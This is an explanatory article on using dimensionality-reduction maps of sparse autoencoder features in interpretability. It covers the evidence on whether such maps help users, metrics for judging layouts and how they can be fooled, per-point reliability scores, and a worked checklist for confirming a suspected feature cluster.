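These checks correct errors in the descriptions. One user chose feature 983, described as references to plants, and found a passage with high activation in which "plant" meant a factory. In the superhero case, feature 9638 was close to feature 6610 on the map. When the user tried other names, feature 9638 was active on modern franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules. The user took this as a sign that it represented something narrower than heroes in general.

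Li, Wen and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students who knew something about autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students looked for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a subject of their choice. Their average ratings were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on all ten questions. The study didn't compare the tool with another one, and the results don't include how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took. One student noticed that relevant and irrelevant features sometimes overlapped on the map. A ranked list of matches wouldn't have this problem, because it is computed from the full 3,072-number vectors.

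### Have maps found anything new?

No published experiment seems to have shown that people with a map find features missed by people with a search box and lists of example passages. The examples above don't show that a map was needed. Anthropic's researchers had noticed several base64 features before they drew the map that confirmed the cluster. A list of features sorted by cosine similarity would give the same neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Li, Michaud and colleagues found the code and mathematics group by clustering, then used t-SNE to display it. ConceptViz's user noticed feature 9638 because it was nearby on the map, but a search for similar descriptions would probably also have returned it.

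The better candidates are observations about the whole collection. Formatting features stand apart from the rest on Goodfire's map, but someone using search would have to suspect they were unusual before looking for them. Similarly, any one description of Marcílio-Jr and Eler's bracket features could pass for an odd but genuine feature, and the problem becomes obvious only when many of them appear together.

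Tools can also give an overview without a map. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, which uses rankings, tables and a histogram of how often features are active. It is meant for finding features related to a text classifier's errors, and a ranking is more direct than a map for that purpose. A fair comparison would give two groups of people the same features and the same amount of time, one group with a map and the other with rankings and search. Hidden among the features would be a small family that neither group had been told about.

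## Checking a map and reading it well

No single score can show that a map is good, because different layouts do well on different scores. De Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets. On the Wikipedia dataset, t-SNE was ahead on neighbours and MDS was ahead on distances, and the results on the other three datasets were much the same. Each cell in the table gives neighbour recall for k = 10, then distance correlation.

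| Method | Mouse cortex cells | Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | Human genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.02 / 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.83 |
| MDS | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.04 / 0.70 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.73 | 0.04 / 0.30 |
| PHATE | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.65 |
| t-SNE | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.68 |
| UMAP | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.46 |

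Even two scores for distances can disagree. De Bodt and colleagues also report σ-distortion, which starts from the ratio of each layout distance to the corresponding data distance. In a perfect scale copy, all these ratios are equal. With ρ for a ratio and ρ̄ for the average ratio,

$$\sigma\text{-distortion} = \text{average of } \Big(\frac{\rho_{ij}}{\bar\rho}-1\Big)^2$$

On all four datasets, PCA has a higher distance correlation than t-SNE, but t-SNE has a lower (better) σ-distortion. On the mouse cells, for example, the σ-distortion is 0.19 for t-SNE and 0.34 for PCA.

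Correlation and σ-distortion can disagree about which layout preserves distances better, even with only three points. Suppose three vectors are 10, 11 and 12 apart. A layout with distances of 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect correlation and a σ-distortion of 0.12, although its largest distance is three times its smallest instead of 1.2 times. A layout with distances of 11, 10 and 11 has a correlation of 0 but a lower, and so better, σ-distortion of 0.008. Anyone who reports that a map "preserves distances" therefore needs to say which measure they used.

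### High scores for meaningless layouts

Trustworthiness can be close to 1 even when a layout has lost every nearest neighbour. Suppose there are 5,000 vectors, k = 7, and each dot's seven nearest dots stand for vectors that rank around 100th in closeness to its own vector in the data. None of the seven is a true neighbour, but trustworthiness is still 0.98 because rank 100 is near the top of a list of 5,000. On the Wikipedia set, with k = 10, false neighbours ranked around 9,700th would give the same score.

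Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, set out to produce bad layouts with good scores. They trained one neural network to predict a dot's score from its vector and position, and a second to place the dots where the predicted score was high. The second network imitated a real layout for the first ten rounds and could then depart from it. In many results, the dots collapsed into a corner or onto one another. A few rounds of pulling and pushing the dots along a graph then gave these layouts more plausible shapes, including a ring and a dumbbell that have no counterpart in the MNIST digits.

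They ran 480 experiments on six datasets, with four layout methods and 17 scores. The table shows two of the MNIST experiments, in which they tried to keep trustworthiness high. Distance consistency is the share of dots closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class. Neighbourhood hit is the share of a dot's neighbours in the layout that belong to its class.

| Score | Isomap layout | Fake made from it | t-SNE layout | Fake made from it |
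|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.763 | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity | 0.919 | 0.870 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Share of true neighbours | 0.151 | 0.292 | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Distance correlation | 0.768 | 0.588 | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| Distance consistency | 0.494 | 0.272 | 0.804 | 0.515 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.855 | 0.675 |

The fake map made from Isomap's kept almost twice as many true neighbours as the original, so its higher trustworthiness score was justified. But people read the shapes of clusters and the gaps between them, which these scores don't measure.

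In another example, from slides by Telea (2025), the fake lowered the trustworthiness of a t-SNE layout only from 0.99 to 0.98, but the Jaccard score fell from 0.37 to 0.13. The Jaccard score is the number of neighbours shared by the data and the layout, divided by the number found in either. Overlap scores like this one and neighbour recall don't count near misses, so a fake is less likely to score well on them.

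Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a layout, but that an inaccurate layout can still score high. They acknowledge that nobody is likely to produce such a layout by accident, though an unlucky starting position could do it. They recommend using four scores together: the share of true neighbours, distance correlation, distance consistency and neighbourhood hit. The last two need class labels, which a map of features rarely has.

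A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) presents measures for the affinities, or link weights, before the program places any dots. If an expected group is missing from the weights, more rounds of layout won't recover it. If the group is in the weights but not on the map, the layout step caused the problem.

### Checking individual dots

An average also does not show where on the map the errors are. A neighbour recall of 0.26 could mean that every dot keeps two or three of its ten neighbours, or that a quarter of the dots keep all ten and the rest keep none. Colouring each dot by its own recall distinguishes the two cases, and de Bodt and colleagues want mapping software to offer such views.

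*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2025) tests whether a dot could just as well have landed in a different cluster, which low recall doesn't show. The test changes one vector slightly, holds all the other dots still, and computes where the changed vector's dot would go.

They first used this idea on 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. They added a vector at the centre of one cluster and moved it in a straight line towards the centre of the other. Its dot stayed with the first cluster until the vector was 47% of the way across, and by 48% it had jumped to the second. Put the clusters at θ and −θ on the map, and let ε be the small amount by which the vector is more similar to the first. If the clusters are far apart on the map, the force on a dot at position y near the midpoint is approximately

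$$\frac{y_\parallel - y_\perp}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} + \frac{\varepsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where y∥ is the part of y along the line between the clusters and y⊥ is the part at right angles to it. The first term pushes the dot away from the midpoint towards one of the clusters, and the second tips it towards the more similar one. A dot can't rest in between, which may be why t-SNE puts a person with parents from two continents inside one parent's cluster.

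The perturbation score measures this risk for each dot. The program shifts vector i by a chosen length λ along each of the three main directions of variation in the data, forwards and backwards, and records the largest move of the dot:

$$\max_{e\,\in\,\{\pm e_1,\pm e_2,\pm e_3\}} \lVert f_i(x_i+\lambda e)-y_i\rVert$$

Here fᵢ gives the best position for the shifted vector while the other dots stay where they are.

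The singularity score detects small, arbitrary fragments instead. It uses the Hessian Hᵢ, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss rises as dot i moves away from its position:

$$\text{singularity}_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H_i)}$$

If the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.01, the loss is steep in one direction and almost flat in the other, and the score is 100. A tiny change in the vector could then move the dot a long way in the flat direction.

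Both scores rely on the assumption that changing one vector hardly affects the other dots. Liu and colleagues checked this by adding a point to datasets of up to 5,000 points and rerunning t-SNE from the existing layout. With 5,000 points, the other dots moved by about 3 to 4% of the layout's overall size. But the assumption can fail badly, as it did when a single added point hid both of Bergam and colleagues' clusters.

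### What the two scores found

In the main test of the perturbation score, Liu and colleagues mapped vectors that an image classifier had produced from ordinary photographs and from pictures of textures, which were absent from its training. t-SNE placed some textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. The area under the ROC curve for distinguishing these textures from regular members averaged 0.75 across the three clusters, so a texture scored higher than a regular member about three times out of four. That is well above chance, but a reader who discarded all dots with high scores would lose many correctly placed ones.

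The score was more precise on a simulated rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points, which t-SNE had torn in two. The points with high scores lay along the tear.

Liu and colleagues use the singularity score to help choose the perplexity. They average the top 5% of scores at each perplexity and pick a value around the point where this average stops falling quickly. This gave a perplexity of 25 for 421 mouse stem cells. For a set of mouse brain cells it gave 95, but 145 preserved neighbourhoods slightly better (0.422 compared with 0.411). Their measure of preservation covers the nearest fifth of all points, so we can learn little from it about the closest neighbours.

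Computing the singularity score for 5,000 points took 16 seconds on a laptop. The exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point, which shortcuts reduced to an average of 0.47 seconds. If the time per point grows in proportion to the number of points, computing the perturbation score for 16,384 features would take about seven hours even with the shortcuts, so it makes more sense to compute it only for the points in question.

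### Shuffled data and repeated runs

scDEED, a method from single-cell biology, asks whether a dot's surroundings are better than chance. According to Liu and colleagues, it correlates each point's distances to its neighbours in the data with those in the layout, then compares the result with correlations from permuted data. Permuting the data destroys the original relationships, so it shows how high a correlation can be by luck. A point whose correlation doesn't clearly exceed that level is dubious.

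Doing better than chance is a low standard for a map. With a 5% threshold, about 820 of 16,384 features would pass even if the layout had preserved nothing. On the torn sheet, scDEED marked most points as dubious, including those far from the tear. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, but their own method competes with scDEED. The two methods also measure different things, since a neighbourhood can be badly distorted without lying on a tear.

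They also tested DynamicViz, which resamples the data, computes many layouts and measures how much each dot's distances to its neighbours vary. It found the tear, but also marked both ends of the sheet as unstable. Resampling with replacement creates exact copies of some vectors, and these copies become each other's nearest neighbours. Drawing a random 80% of the vectors without replacement avoids such copies.

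Chen and colleagues separate several questions that people often group together as "stability". Rerunning the program with the same seed shows only that it can repeat its own result. Changing the seed shows how much the map depends on chance, and making small changes to the data shows how much it depends on the particular sample. None of these tests measures accuracy, because a pattern can appear in every run and still be wrong. t-SNE, for example, evens out density every time it runs.

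Changing the settings or the method is a harder test, because different methods produce different errors. De Bodt and colleagues recommend stating the range of settings tried and publishing additional layouts as supplementary material. Readers can then judge whether the map shown is typical or was chosen because it looked best.

### Checking a suspected cluster

De Bodt and colleagues say that researchers still need dedicated tools for confirming patterns seen on a map. Much of the work can be done by hand. Take the earlier example of an isolated group of forty features about dates, now on a map of 16,384 features laid out from their decoder directions. (All the results below are invented.)

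1. Write down the claim and the list of members before computing anything. "These forty directions form a group" is a claim about the dictionary, whereas "the model treats dates differently from other numbers" is a claim about the model and needs more evidence.

2. Find each member's ten nearest neighbours in the original space. By chance, an average of 0.02 of the ten would be in the group. If the average is seven, the layout didn't invent the group. If it is one, the group is probably an artefact. Outsiders that appear on many of these lists may be members that the layout put elsewhere.

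3. Measure separation and density in the original space. If members are on average 0.60 apart in cosine distance, and 0.75 from features about other numbers, the silhouette score is about 0.20, however wide the gap on the map. For comparison, pick 1,000 features at random, group each with its 39 nearest neighbours and compute the same score. If 300 of those groups score as high, the date group is nothing special. The distance to the k-th neighbour shows whether the group is also unusually dense.

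4. Compute the layout again with other seeds, with 10, 30 and 50 neighbours, and with a second method. Each time, count how many of a member's ten nearest dots belong to the group. If the group holds together only with 10 neighbours, it may be a fragment of something larger.

5. Read members and non-members together. Mix the forty with the forty nearest outsiders, hide the labels, and ask someone to sort them using only the passages that activate them. If the reader also sorts thirty outsiders under "dates", then dates are not what sets the group apart. Hiding the labels matters because a labelling prompt can itself create a group, as probably happened with the features about angle brackets in Concept Explorer.

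6. Test the claim on new inputs. Write pairs such as "She arrived on 12 May" and "She bought 12 lemons", predict which features will be active, and then run the model. The sentences must be new, because the old passages are where the labels came from.

7. Intervene on the model. Suppress the forty features while the model answers questions about dates and about other quantities, and do the same with forty unrelated features that are active equally often. If only the date answers get worse, and only when the date features are suppressed, the group matters to the model's behaviour.

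A group can pass the first five steps and fail the last two, which would make it a real group of directions with no demonstrated role in the model. The steps also differ in how much they depend on the map. The second step uses the same distances as the layout, so it tests the drawing but can't reveal a poor choice of vectors or distance, which the new inputs and the intervention can.

### How people use and misuse these maps

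There is less evidence about how people read these maps than about the algorithms that make them. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, a guide to reading such layouts, cites a survey by Sedlmair and others of 22 people who had used dimensionality reduction to analyse data. Thirteen struggled, six failed, and the other three managed without trouble.

De Bodt and colleagues summarise several later studies. One from 2021 found that the most effective method depends on the task, so a layout that helps people find clusters may not suit another purpose. A 2012 comparison found that novices preferred layouts with gradual, continuous structure, while experts' preferences varied with the dataset. The experts were right to vary, because not all data form clumps.

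People also choose layouts for their looks. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias, and de Bodt and colleagues report that participants preferred eye-catching layouts, partly because of well-separated classes. This preference favours methods that exaggerate separation. *DumbleDR*, which presents a way to predict people's preferences, notes that users often compare layouts side by side and pick the best by eye, without considering what each method preserves.

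In the five studies reported in *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, people judged the separation of classes in the same scatterplot differently depending on which scatterplots they had just seen. Someone who has just looked at a UMAP map may therefore find the clusters on a t-SNE map less distinct than they otherwise would.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 published papers, then interviewed users of these methods and experts on them. They found that practitioners frequently used t-SNE and UMAP to study how clusters relate to one another, although distances between clusters on these maps often don't reflect distances in the data. They attribute this misuse mainly to a limited understanding of the methods.

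Readers can make the same mistake with cluster size. In the journal version of the paper, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show a dataset that already has two dimensions, so a perfect layout exists. t-SNE and UMAP separate its clusters well but distort the distances. densMAP and UMATO, two variants of UMAP, better preserve the distances and the density of the clusters.

The problem extends beyond t-SNE and UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, and finds that PCA is much more common there. Researchers in these fields often use the pictures to confirm hypotheses as well as to find them.

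A few drawing choices can discourage false readings. De Bodt and colleagues advise removing tick marks from t-SNE and UMAP maps, because ticks suggest that the distances are measurable. They also advise dropping axis titles such as "t-SNE 1", since rotating the layout changes nothing, and using the same scale for both axes. If a map is central to an argument, they recommend reporting a score such as neighbour recall and stating in the text that distances between clusters may mean nothing.

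Neither the pathologists' test of activation atlases nor the student ratings of ConceptViz measured how well people read positions on an interpretability map. This would be fairly easy to test on a feature map, because the original vectors supply the correct answers. Participants could look at two pairs of dots and say which pair represents more similar features, or compare two clusters and say which is more varied. Including an "impossible to tell" option would show whether they know when the answer can't be read from the map.
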